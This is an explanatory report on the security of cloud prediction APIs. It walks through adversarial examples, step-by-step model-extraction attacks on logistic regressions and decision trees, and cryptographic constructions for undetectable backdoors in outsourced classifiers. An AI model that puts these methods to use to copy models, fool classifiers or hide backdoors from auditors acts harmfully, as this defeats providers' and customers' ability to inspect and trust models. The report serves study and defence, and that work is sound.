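# Machine-learning-as-a-service platforms and the security risks of prediction APIs

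## How a cloud platform trains and hosts a classifier

Machine learning as a service is a branch of cloud computing in which a company trains and hosts machine-learning models on its own computers and answers queries about new data for a fee. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell such services, and smaller firms such as BigML and Clarifai entered the market in the 2010s. Many of the models are classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. They can sort photographs by what they show, emails as spam or not, and card payments as honest or fraudulent. The company that runs the platform is the provider. The customer trains or rents a classifier there, usually to build it into an application, and the end user is the person who uses that application or is affected by its decisions.

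The customer gets a working classifier without owning the machines or knowing much about machine learning. In most cases the model stays on the provider's servers, and the customer's application reaches it only through a prediction API, which takes an input and returns the classifier's answer. Research on the security of these platforms starts from those answers, because each one reveals a little about the model. Someone who chooses inputs carefully can learn enough to build an approximate copy of the model, infer something about its training data, or find inputs it misclassifies.

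### What a classifier computes

Handwritten digits are the usual test case. The MNIST collection holds 60,000 small grey images of the digits 0 to 9 for training and another 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 and 1. An image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, x, or in geometrical terms a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A classifier F turns x into ten numbers, F₀(x) to F₉(x), one for each digit, which add up to 1. These are the class probabilities, or confidence scores. The label is the class with the highest score:

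label(x) = arg max over j of Fⱼ(x)

The scores are only loosely probabilities. The way they are calculated does not guarantee that a classifier is right nine times in ten when its top score is 0.9.

One of the simplest classifiers of this kind is multinomial logistic regression. For each class j it keeps a list of 784 weights, wⱼ, and one constant, βⱼ. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds everything up to get zⱼ = wⱼ · x + βⱼ, and converts the ten sums into probabilities:

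Fⱼ(x) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Ten digits therefore require 10 × 785 = 7,850 adjustable numbers, called the model's parameters. A deep neural network chains several such steps, called layers, with a non-linear function between them, so each layer works on the previous layer's output.

Training is the search for good parameters. The training program runs labelled examples through the classifier and measures its error with a cost function, which is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The program then computes the gradient, a list of derivatives with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the cost would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The program lowers the cost by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, and it repeats this process many times.

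A trained classifier divides the input space into regions by label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. For logistic regression, the boundary consists of flat pieces, because classes i and j tie on the plane (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + βᵢ − βⱼ = 0. A deep network's boundary is curved, and no usable formula describes it. The training data also leave much of it undetermined. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 784-pixel images with 256 shades of grey, a number with almost 1,900 digits, and a few tens of thousands of examples constrain the boundary only near images that look like handwriting.

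The gradient can also be used to push a classifier towards a mistake. With the parameters held fixed, the derivatives of the cost with respect to the pixels show which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the cost. Even tiny changes to each pixel can add up. In an invented example, a two-class logistic regression gives an image a probability of 0.9 for its correct class, and the model's weights have an average size of 0.1. The probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so z is about 2.2. If every pixel shifts by 0.05, a twentieth of its range, in the direction that lowers z, then z falls by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.9. The probability drops to about 0.15, and the classifier chooses the wrong label.

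An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still judges it correctly. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies the altered one as a yield sign. Researchers define "slightly" by setting a perturbation bound. An ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any one component of the input. An ℓ2 bound limits the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each component. The same ℓ∞ bound permits a greater ℓ2 length when the input has more components. Papernot and colleagues used an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 for their main results on digits, which have 784 components, and this permits an ℓ2 length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. On the colour traffic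 signs in the same paper, which have 3,072 components, it permits up to 16.6. Neither bound measures what a person perceives, and a shift of 0.3 across a whole digit is plain to see even though the digit stays legible. An attack's success rate means little without its perturbation bound.

### From uploaded data to a metered endpoint

Customers handle little of this themselves in Google's current image service, which is part of a product family called AutoML, short for automated machine learning. Google Cloud's *AutoML beginner's guide* describes a hypothetical architectural preservation board that wants to sort hundreds of thousands of photographs of houses by style, and an intern who has labelled a few hundred of them.

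The board first uploads its photographs to Google's storage, together with a file that gives the location and label of each image, and grants a Google-managed account permission to read them. The board chooses both the classes and the examples, and it has more influence at this step than at any later one. Google Cloud's *Prepare image training data for classification* recommends about 1,000 images per label and sets the minimum at 10, while the beginner's guide sets it at 100. It also advises customers to train on images like those the classifier will later receive, including blurred ones if the pictures will come from a security camera, and to consider adding a class for "none of the above". Without such a class, a classifier that must pick one label will assign one even to a picture that fits none of them.

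The platform then splits the images into three sets. By default, 80% go into the training set, which the program uses to fit the parameters. Another 10% go into the validation set, which it uses to compare different settings, and the last 10% go into the test set, which it does not use until training is over. The customer can change these proportions or assign the images by hand.

According to Google Cloud's *Train an image classification model*, a customer starting a training run names the model, decides whether an image may have more than one label, and may cap the computing time. The cap can be from 8 to 800 node hours, where a node is one machine. The default is 192, equivalent to eight machines running for a day. The provider's software uses the validation set to choose the algorithm, the number of layers and the size of the gradient steps. These settings are called hyperparameters,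 and the form has no fields for them. Customers with tables instead of images also choose which column to predict and which columns to predict it from.

When training ends, the customer gets an email and a page of results. The page shows the classifier's scores on the test images and the effect of changing the score threshold, the confidence above which the application will act on a label. Raising the threshold tends to improve precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and reduce recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds). The customer can use these results to see how often the classifier errs, then go back and repair the data. The page does not show the classifier's parameters. The test images come from the same upload as the training images, and nobody has altered them to cause an error, so a classifier can score 95% on them and still fail on most adversarial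 examples.

To use the classifier, the customer creates an endpoint, a network address that receives queries for the model, and deploys the model to it. Google Cloud's *Hello image data* shows beginners how to do this in a web console. An application then sends an image to the endpoint and waits for the answer. For a backlog such as the board's archive, Google Cloud's *Get inferences from an image classification model* suggests batch queries, which process many images in one request and need no endpoint.

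Providers meter prediction queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported that Google and BigML let a model's owner charge other people for using it. Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, while BigML's ranged from $0.10 to $5 per 1,000, depending on the subscription. Amazon took about a tenth of a second to answer a query, and BigML took half a second. Tramèr and colleagues add that a provider may count on query fees to recover its training costs, which gives the provider, as well as the model's owner, a reason to keep finished models on the provider's machines.

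### Three digit classifiers from 2016

Papernot and colleagues followed these steps at three providers, using MNIST digits and their own accounts. They wanted to fool the resulting classifiers, and they succeeded with most of the images they altered.

Researchers uploaded 50,000 labelled digits to MetaMind, a start-up that offered deep learning online, and 36 hours later had a deep neural network with an accuracy of 94.97%. They learned little else about the network, because MetaMind gave no access to the training algorithm, architecture or parameters, and its API answered each query with only a label.

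Amazon Machine Learning was much quicker. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the digits as a table, chose "multiclass" as the type of model and left the other settings at their defaults. A few minutes later they had a classifier with an accuracy of 92.17%. The service also returned probabilities, which they discarded in order to test an attacker who sees only labels. Amazon's documentation identified the method as multinomial logistic regression, so anyone who read the manual knew the form of F, if not its 7,850 or so parameters. (The exact count depends on how Amazon transformed the pixels first, which it documented only in part.)

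Google's Prediction API let the customer specify only that the task had several classes. The API reported an accuracy of 92%, but Papernot and colleagues could not find out what kind of model it used.

These accuracies do not support a strict ranking. MetaMind computed its figure on a tenth of the uploaded training samples, which it had set aside for validation, while the other two figures refer to the separate MNIST test set. In Amazon's case, the gap of almost three points probably does reflect the advantage of a deep network over logistic regression, but the experiment was not designed to compare providers and should not be used that way. The services differed more clearly in what they disclosed, since one published its method and the other two did not. All three had automated training so thoroughly that the researchers could not improve the result. Other services of the time gave customers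 more control. According to the survey by Tramèr and colleagues, Microsoft and BigML let customers choose the class of model, whereas Amazon and Google made that choice themselves and did not let anyone download the finished model.

### The services in October 2026

None of the three services still takes new customers. Salesforce bought MetaMind in 2016. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, Amazon no longer updates that service or accepts new users for it, and recommends Amazon SageMaker AI instead. Google shut down the Prediction API on April 30, 2018 and sent its users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine, which was later renamed AI Platform and then replaced by Vertex AI. On April 22, 2026, Vertex AI became part of what Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* call the Agent Platform. Google Cloud deleted everything on the old AI Platform's prediction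 service after the shutdown of April 7, 2025, including the models of customers who had not moved. Microsoft's service from the same generation has also closed; Microsoft's *Machine Learning Studio (classic)* gives its start as May 2015 and its end as August 31, 2024.

A published result about "Google" or "Amazon" describes a product as it was in a particular year, and some of those products no longer exist. But the steps from data upload to prediction endpoint have stayed the same through every change of name, so a service's retirement is weak evidence that its risks are gone.

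Providers now sell classification in four forms, which differ in how much the customer knows about the model. The form closest to the 2016 services is a classifier that the provider trains on the customer's data. Google Cloud still offers this for images and tables (*Train and use your own models*), Amazon sells it through SageMaker AI, and Microsoft sells it through Azure Machine Learning. The customer knows the training examples and the classes but, when training is automatic, usually does not know the details of the method.

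For a ready-made classifier, the provider chooses the classes and collects the training data. The customer only sends inputs and does not know the training examples. Amazon Rekognition, Google's Cloud Vision and Microsoft's Image Analysis recognise common objects and scenes in this way, and Clarifai built its business on similar models. Because many customers query the same model, an image that fools one application would presumably fool others.

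A customer can also bring its own model and rent only the endpoint. In Google's tutorial *Prototype to Production*, the customer imports a finished flower classifier into Google's model registry and deploys it from there. The customer has full control over the training, including any measures against adversarial examples, and knows every parameter, so the model is hidden only from the people who query it.

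The newest approach uses a general language model instead of a purpose-built classifier. Google Cloud customers could train text classifiers with AutoML Text until September 2024, but Google now directs them to its language model, Gemini. The customer writes an instruction that names the classes, adds the text, and takes the label from the reply. The customer can also train the model further on labelled examples. A language model also computes probabilities, but over possible next pieces of text, and the application has to handle replies that may contain a class the customer never listed.

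Several of the more specialised services are closing. *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026), from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, reproduces AWS's own lists as of July 3. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* advises customers who trained image classifiers with Custom Vision to move to Azure Machine Learning. Microsoft is also withdrawing its ready-made Image Analysis API, and the oldest versions of its Computer Vision API had already reached their withdrawal date by this autumn, according to Microsoft's *Updates Archives* (2023).

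| Service | What it sells | State in early October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker AI | Training on customer data; rented endpoints | Core service unaffected; nine features closed to new customers on July 30, 2026 | Classmethod |
| Amazon Rekognition | Ready-made image and video analysis | Main service on no closure list in July; streaming events and batch image moderation closed to new customers | Classmethod |
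| Amazon Lookout for Vision | Training on customer images | Ended October 31, 2025 | Classmethod |
| Amazon Fraud Detector | Training on customer records | Ends October 7, 2026 | Classmethod |
| Google AutoML for images and tables | Training on customer data | Open, under the Agent Platform name | Google Cloud |
| Google AutoML Text | Training on customer texts | Ended June 15, 2025 | Google Cloud |
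| Azure Custom Vision | Training on customer images | Retirement announced; full support for existing customers until September 25, 2028 | Microsoft |
| Azure Image Analysis API | Ready-made image analysis | Ends September 25, 2028 | Microsoft |
| Azure Computer Vision API, versions 1.0 to 3.1 | Ready-made image analysis | Retirement date September 13, 2026 | Microsoft |

Some of the features being phased out let customers examine a classifier more closely. The nine SageMaker features include Clarify, which helps explain a model's predictions and check them for bias, and Model Monitor, which watches a deployed model for changes in its data and performance. Existing customers can keep using both, but neither will get new features. Google will switch off Vertex Explainable AI, its tool for explaining predictions, on March 16, 2027, and suggests open-source libraries instead.

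## What a prediction interface shows, and who can use it against whom

Two prediction APIs that run the same classifier can reveal very different amounts about it. An API that returns only the predicted label reveals the least. With ten classes, each label carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, and less if the user could have guessed it.

A full list of confidence scores can carry much more information than a label alone. If an API returns ten scores to four decimal places and they add up to 1, about 2.8 × 10³⁰ different responses are possible, so each response could carry up to 101 bits. Real responses carry less, because a confident classifier gives nine of the ten classes scores close to zero. But some services return many more digits. In a forum post titled *Troubleshooting Vertex AutoML*, a Google customer quotes a score of 2.731270721742507 × 10⁻¹² for a class that the classifier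 had almost ruled out.

The extra digits matter because they show the effect of small changes. In the invented two-class example, an image has a probability of 0.9 for its correct class. Shifting one pixel by 0.05 against a weight of 0.1 lowers that probability to 0.8995. An attacker who sees four decimal places learns that the change helped and can test every other pixel in the same way. An attacker who sees only two decimal places, or only the label, gets the same answer before and after the change. Exact scores also give the attacker equations for the model's parameters, which makes the classifier much easier to copy.

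An API that returns only the top few classes falls in between. The names of the top three classes out of ten, in order, carry at most 9.5 bits of information, and their scores add more.

Some services also explain their decisions, and one explanation can replace many queries. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) studies LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear formula, e · u + b, to the classifier's answers for inputs u near the queried input x. If two classes tie where the formula equals t, then x is about |e · x + b − t| / ‖e‖ from the decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation is more direct because it returns a changed input x′ that gets a different label. The boundary must lie between x and x′, so its distance from x is at most the length of x′ − x. If x′ still looks like the original class to a person, the service has supplied an adversarial example. *XposedMIA*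 uses these distances to infer which records were in the training data.

Response time and the handling of incomplete inputs are harder to rank, because what they reveal depends on how the provider built the service. For example, a decision tree classifies an input by testing its fields in sequence. If a query leaves out a field and the service returns the result for the point where testing stopped, an attacker can map the tree branch by branch, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2016.

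The best recent evidence on timing concerns language models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language-model services, describes a late-2024 audit of 17 commercial APIs. Eight of them stored their processing of a prompt's opening so that they could respond faster to later prompts that began the same way, and seven of those eight shared the stored work between users. One customer could therefore use a fast answer to learn what another had sent. This matters for classification when a general language model does the classifying, but the audit does not show that purpose-built image classifiers leak in the same way.

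### What the services return by default

Amazon and Google have different defaults, and Amazon's also vary by product. According to AWS's *Configure inference output in generated containers*, models from SageMaker Autopilot, Amazon's automated training tool, return only the predicted label unless the customer asks for more. The default is the same in AWS's China regions. SageMaker's linear learner, a simpler algorithm, returns scores along with the label, according to AWS's *Linear learner response formats*. The sample program in Google Cloud's *Predict for tabular classification* prints every class with its score, and customers can also request an explanation, as described in Google Cloud's *Get online inferences and explanations*.

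| Service | What it returns | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Autopilot | Label only; class probabilities if the customer asks for them | AWS |
| SageMaker linear learner, two classes | Label and one score | AWS |
| SageMaker linear learner, more than two classes | Label and a score for every class | AWS |
| Google classification of tables | Every class with its score; an explanation if the customer asks for one | Google Cloud, Google Cloud |

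These defaults determine what the customer's application receives. The application may pass on less to its end users, or more than its developers intended. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers class scores that end up in logs or API responses although the system does not need them and end users have no reason to see them.

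An application can also reveal labels to people who have no access to an API. If a website blocks one post and publishes another, the person who wrote them learns something about its classifier. MITRE ATLAS lists this as a separate technique, *AI-Enabled Product or Service*. Each decision to block or publish reveals at most one bit. It is also less reliable than a label from an API, because the website may block a post only when the score passes some threshold, or a human moderator may have made the decision.

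### Label-only access

Papernot and colleagues gave the weakest useful form of access a precise definition. They call the hosted classifier an oracle, O, because it answers questions without showing its workings. It computes a score Oⱼ(x) for each class j, but the attacker sees only

Õ(x) = arg max over j of Oⱼ(x)

The attacker may choose any input x and has no scores, parameters or training data. Starting from an input that the classifier labels correctly, the attacker looks for the smallest change z that produces a different label:

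minimise ‖z‖ subject to Õ(x + z) ≠ Õ(x)

In practice, any z within the perturbation bound is acceptable. Papernot and colleagues count every wrong label as a success. An attacker who needs a specific wrong label, such as "approved", has a harder task.

For a logistic regression with known parameters, the smallest change to x that alters its label can be computed exactly if we ignore the limits on pixel values. If x has label i, its distance from a tie with class j is ((wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + βᵢ − βⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, and the shortest path to another label is toward the class j ≠ i with the smallest distance. For a deep network, an attacker who knows the parameters follows the gradient. Labels do not supply a gradient, because the returned label Õ(x) stays the same until x crosses the decision boundary and then jumps. The attacker therefore learns nothing from almost every small test change.

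The definition also assumes several things that a real attacker may not have, including knowledge of the task and the input format. Papernot and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since anyone attacking an image classifier presumably knows that it takes images. But an application may shrink or compress a picture before passing it to the classifier, which could erase a carefully chosen change of a few grey levels.

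The attacker must also be able to choose the input, which is easy with an API. A car's classifier, however, gets its input from a camera, so an attacker would have to alter a physical stop sign with paint or stickers. Someone trying to fool a fraud detector can choose the amount of a payment but cannot easily change the account's history.

Choosing useful queries is often a bigger obstacle than paying for them. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 10,000 labels cost $5, but nobody can try every possible image, and random ones do not help much. When Papernot and colleagues queried a classifier with random noise, the copies they trained on its answers did not learn the task. An end user who tests a website's filter also risks losing their account, because each query is a real post and the site may close accounts that have too many posts rejected.

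Finally, the attacker must avoid detection until the attack is finished. Papernot and colleagues point out that large numbers of queries are easy to detect, but this protects the provider only if someone monitors the queries.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for ranking the risks to a machine-learning system, multiplies together scores for such conditions. The system's owner scores each condition from 0 to 1 for a particular attacker, and the product measures how feasible the attack is before further scaling. Four conditions scored 0.5 each give 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The product is useful for ranking but is not a probability, because the scores are the owner's judgements and the conditions may depend on each other. *FRAME* also sets the risk of score-based attacks to zero when a system returns only decisions. This is reasonable, but label-only attacks remain possible.

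### Attackers and their aims

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on classifiers by three goals. An availability attack stops others from using the service, for example by sending inputs that take unusually long to process. An integrity attack, such as one using adversarial examples, makes the classifier give wrong answers. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Copying a model therefore counts as a privacy attack, even though the victim is usually a company protecting a product.

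The taxonomy also lists six capabilities an attacker may have, including control over the training data, the source code and the inputs of a finished model. Of the six, query access matters most for prediction APIs. Vassilev and colleagues use this term whether the service returns labels or scores, so an attack that requires only "query access" may still fail against a service that returns labels alone. Their term "label limit" describes an attacker who can tamper with training examples but not their labels, and is unrelated to label-only access.

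They also classify attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. By this standard, an attacker who knew the type of model from Amazon's manual in 2016 was a grey-box attacker. The distinction is important when reading the literature because 52% of the records in Shapira and colleagues' collection of published attacks describe white-box attacks, which someone outside the provider usually cannot carry out directly against a hosted classifier.

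An outsider has no contract with the provider or the customer and may see only what an application does in public. But if the provider sells access to anyone, the outsider can become a customer and receive the API's full responses.

A paying customer may attack the provider by copying its ready-made classifier, and MITRE's *Extract AI Model* lists avoiding per-query fees as a motive. A customer can also attack other customers. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes attackers who look for weaknesses through an API and then target applications that rely on the same model. An attacker could test thousands of altered images on their own account and send only the successful one to the victim's application, whose operator would have little reason to suspect a single query.

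An end user who attacks a customer's application usually wants one favourable decision, such as approval of a loan or a post. This attacker sees the least and can make the fewest attempts. The attack harms the customer, who acts on the wrong label, and sometimes other end users.

Attacks on training data harm a different group, the people whose information is in it. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* notes that this data may include information that identifies people. They may never have used the service or heard of it, and any of the three attackers above could be trying to learn about them.

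### What a customer cannot check about the provider

All of these attackers are outside the provider, and most research assumes that the provider is honest. The customer also has to trust the provider on many points. The provider may serve a different model from the one the customer paid for, or may have trained the model differently from what the contract says.

Zhou and colleagues include the provider among their six classes of adversary and define what an honest one owes its customers. Let M* be the model in the contract and S the program that really answers the queries. The provider maintains service integrity if, for every input x in the customer's workload,

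D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

The first condition limits the difference D between the two models' outputs to ε, a small allowance for harmless numerical differences between machines. The second requires the bill c to match the published price π for the work done, τ_S(x). Language-model services measure this work in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model can violate the first condition, and one that overstates the number of tokens violates the second.

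If a classification service charges by the query, customers can check the bill by counting their queries. This is harder with a language model that charges for hidden reasoning. Checking the model itself is no easier for a classifier than for a language model. Customers who uploaded a finished model can run their own copy and compare the answers. Customers whose classifier came from the provider's automated training have no copy, but they can store the labels for a fixed set of images and send the same images again later. This may catch a change in the model, but it cannot show that the model was right to begin with.

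There is some evidence that models at endpoints differ from what customers expect. Zhou and colleagues report an audit of nine companies that served Meta's openly published Llama language models in mid-2024. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs followed a different distribution from those of Meta's own version. The audit does not show why, and a provider may compress a model to save money without intending to deceive anyone. The audit was possible only because Meta had published the original models.

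### Backdoors in outsourced training

A provider that trains the model can also plant a backdoor in it, a secret way of changing its answers, which is worse than swapping the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company has built in a backdoor and sells applicants advice on how to alter a few digits of their application so that the bank approves it.

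Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be impossible to detect in practice. Their first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, a dishonest provider can add a backdoor to a classifier trained by any procedure, and no efficient test that only queries the classifier can distinguish it from one without a backdoor.

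The construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can verify with a public key. The provider adds a verifier to the honest classifier, which treats most of each input as the message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs don't contain a valid signature, so the model returns the honest classifier's answer. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever the provider wants. The bank could test applications for years without hitting a valid signature by chance. Even someone who has seen many signed applications cannot sign a new one without the secret key.

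The input must have enough room to hide the signature. In a digit image, the lowest-order bits of the 784 pixels are more than enough to hold a common 512-bit signature, and using them changes each pixel by at most 1/255. A loan application with a few short fields has much less room, so the bank may work better as an illustration of this method than as a target for it.

Anyone who can read the model's code could notice the verifier, but a customer of a hosted classifier cannot read the code, so the theorem fully covers this customer. But a provider that hosts the model does not need a backdoor to cheat, because it can return a false answer. The backdoor is more useful if the model later moves elsewhere, or if an auditor checks that the recorded decisions came from the recorded model.

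The second theorem hides the backdoor even from someone who has the training data and every parameter. It applies to a method called Random Fourier Features, which classifies an input by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sgn(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest provider draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then fits the weights wᵢ to the data. A dishonest provider draws each gᵢ so that it looks random but has a dot product with a secret list of numbers k that is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term and flips the label. The dishonest provider otherwise follows the agreed procedure.

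Detecting this would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. With this backdoor, unlike with the signatures, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find k by subtracting one from the other. The theorem covers only a simple network with one hidden layer, though Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one other simple type. They describe this part of their work as a proof of concept. It does not show that a provider could hide a backdoor equally well in a deep image classifier's parameters, and neither theorem is evidence that any provider has tried.

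A person who can tamper only with training labels, such as a contractor who labels the customer's images, has less power than the provider. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a secret trigger, then a defender with the same number of examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, can run the same training and get a program that recognises it too. Kaneko assumes that the defender has these examples, which may be hard to collect in practice. The argument does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because there the provider controls the randomness and the parameters as well as the labels.

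Further training by the customer does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves all of its parameters unchanged. A better remedy is for the provider to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program with random numbers it could not choose. This requires the provider's cooperation and an agreed program, but customers of automated training pay the provider to choose the method. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case open. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for language-model services and found that customers could adopt 20 without the provider's help, but none of those 20 used cryptography or special hardware to protect against the provider.

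## Copying a hosted classifier from its answers

In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied classifiers hosted by Amazon and BigML so closely that the copies gave the same labels as the originals for every input they tested. The attacks took between 278 and 4,013 queries. The researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts, and they told the companies about the results in February 2016.

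In model extraction, an attacker builds a copy of a hosted classifier from its answers. The number of queries the attacker needs depends mainly on the type of model and on whether the API returns scores or only labels.

### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression with two classes is the easiest model to copy. It gives an input x the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Rearranging the formula gives

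ln(p/(1 − p)) = w · x + b

The attacker chose x and received p, so only the d weights and b are unknown. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are enough to find all the parameters if no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, and its secret parameters are w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. Three queries reveal them:

| Query | Score returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What it equals |
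|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | w₂ + b |

The first row gives b = 0.5. Subtracting this from the other two rows gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.

Rounding the scores does little to stop this. If the API returns 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the same steps give weights of about (1.95, −0.98) and a constant of about 0.49. All three parameters are about 2% too small in magnitude, but a label depends only on whether w · x + b is positive, and shrinking every parameter by the same factor does not change that. The original's decision boundary is the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, and the copy's is x₂ = 1.99x₁ + 0.5. The two classifiers disagree only on points in the thin wedge between these lines.

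Rounding hurts the attacker more when a score is close to 0 or 1. A rounded score of 0.99 could come from any value of ln(p/(1 − p)) from 4.2 to 5.3, and a score of 1.00 gives no finite value. An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing inputs whose scores are closer to 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. Rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect their copies of logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries. BigML returned five decimal places at the time, and Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

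For two-class logistic regressions with unrounded scores, the attack needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model has, not on the amount of training data. A customer could therefore upload a huge data set, pay for the training, copy the model with about a hundred queries and never pay another prediction fee.

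With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear. The attacker starts with a guess and adjusts the copy's parameters until its scores match those the service returned, much as in ordinary training. For logistic regression, this search has a single best answer. A model that sorts 64-pixel images of digits into ten classes has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters, and 650 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on every tested input.

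A neural network is harder to copy because the search for its parameters can settle on a solution that fits fairly well but is not the best one. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 parameters. The copy agreed with the original on 98.68% of the test data when they used one query per parameter, and on 99.96% when they used five.

Amazon's service complicated the attack by transforming the data before classifying them. By default, it sorted each numerical field into bins that held equal numbers of training records and gave each bin its own weight. The attackers first had to find the edges of the bins, so they changed one field at a time and looked for the values at which the score jumped.

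Amazon also accepted incomplete inputs and treated every missing field as zero, so a query with only one field filled in gave an equation with very few unknowns. Where the documentation lacked details, Tramèr and colleagues guessed how the service worked, built a copy based on that guess and checked whether it matched. Copying a model that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

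### Tracing a decision tree

The tests in a decision tree end at leaves, each with a label and a score. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, so there is no smooth formula to solve, but the score can identify the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues used these scores to map whole trees in what they call a path-finding attack.

An example is a decision tree that sorts objects by size, from 0 to 100, and by colour. The attacker first asks about a red object of size 50 and notes the answer. Changing the size to 0 or 100 changes the answer, so the tree must test size. The attacker keeps halving the intervals and finds that the answer changes at 40 and at 60. Trying other colours at size 50 shows that only red objects reach this leaf. The attacker now knows that the leaf covers red objects between sizes 40 and 60, and each different answer has revealed another leaf to explore.

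The attack can fail when several leaves of a decision tree share the same label and score. One tree, trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The attack missed many of its branches, and the copy agreed with the original on only 92.45% of the test data.

Attackers could solve most of this problem by sending incomplete inputs. On BigML, an empty query stopped at the tree's first test and returned the result for that point. The attacker could then fill in one field at a time, and only the field used in that test would change the answer. Repeating this at each new point revealed the tree from the top down. BigML's responses even listed the fields that the tree had tried to use, so the attacker could see which field to fill in next.

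With incomplete inputs, the copy of the steak tree agreed with the original on all the test data and took only about 10% more queries. For a 318-leaf tree of tax patterns, incomplete inputs reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

The main results for the two services were as follows. The copies matched the originals on every tested input in all four cases.

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
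|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Rounding protects some trees better than it protects logistic regression, because it gives more leaves the same scores. Rounding to three or four decimal places badly weakened the attack on several trees. Two others, including the tax tree, remained just as easy to copy until the scores were rounded to two.

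After *Wired* covered the research, BigML argued in a blog post, atakancetinsoy's *Hype or Reality?*, that the attacks posed no threat to its platform. It said customers could already download their own models and get predictions from them for free. In its view, the attack mattered only if a customer sold predictions from a secret model, and it said only the researchers had set one up. The company also called many of the results obvious, since any model that returns predictions can be used to label data, and anyone can train another model on that data. It said worried sellers could charge more per prediction or combine many trees, and that it could easily detect and slow down a systematic search.

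This is a good defence of BigML's business, but it does not contradict any of the measurements. It applies less to Amazon and Google, because they did not let customers download finished models. Tramèr and colleagues agreed that combinations of trees would probably be harder to copy, though they had not tested this. Higher prices would also put off honest buyers. At a dollar per prediction, copying the credit-risk tree would cost $1,150, while a buyer with 10,000 loan applications would pay $10,000 to have them checked. That buyer would have a strong reason to copy the tree instead.

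### Copying from labels alone

A provider can block all of these attacks by returning only labels. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had already shown in 2005 how to copy a two-class linear classifier from labels alone, in research on how spammers might get past filters. Their method finds points on the decision boundary by line search, which moves along a straight line until the label changes and then narrows down where it changed.

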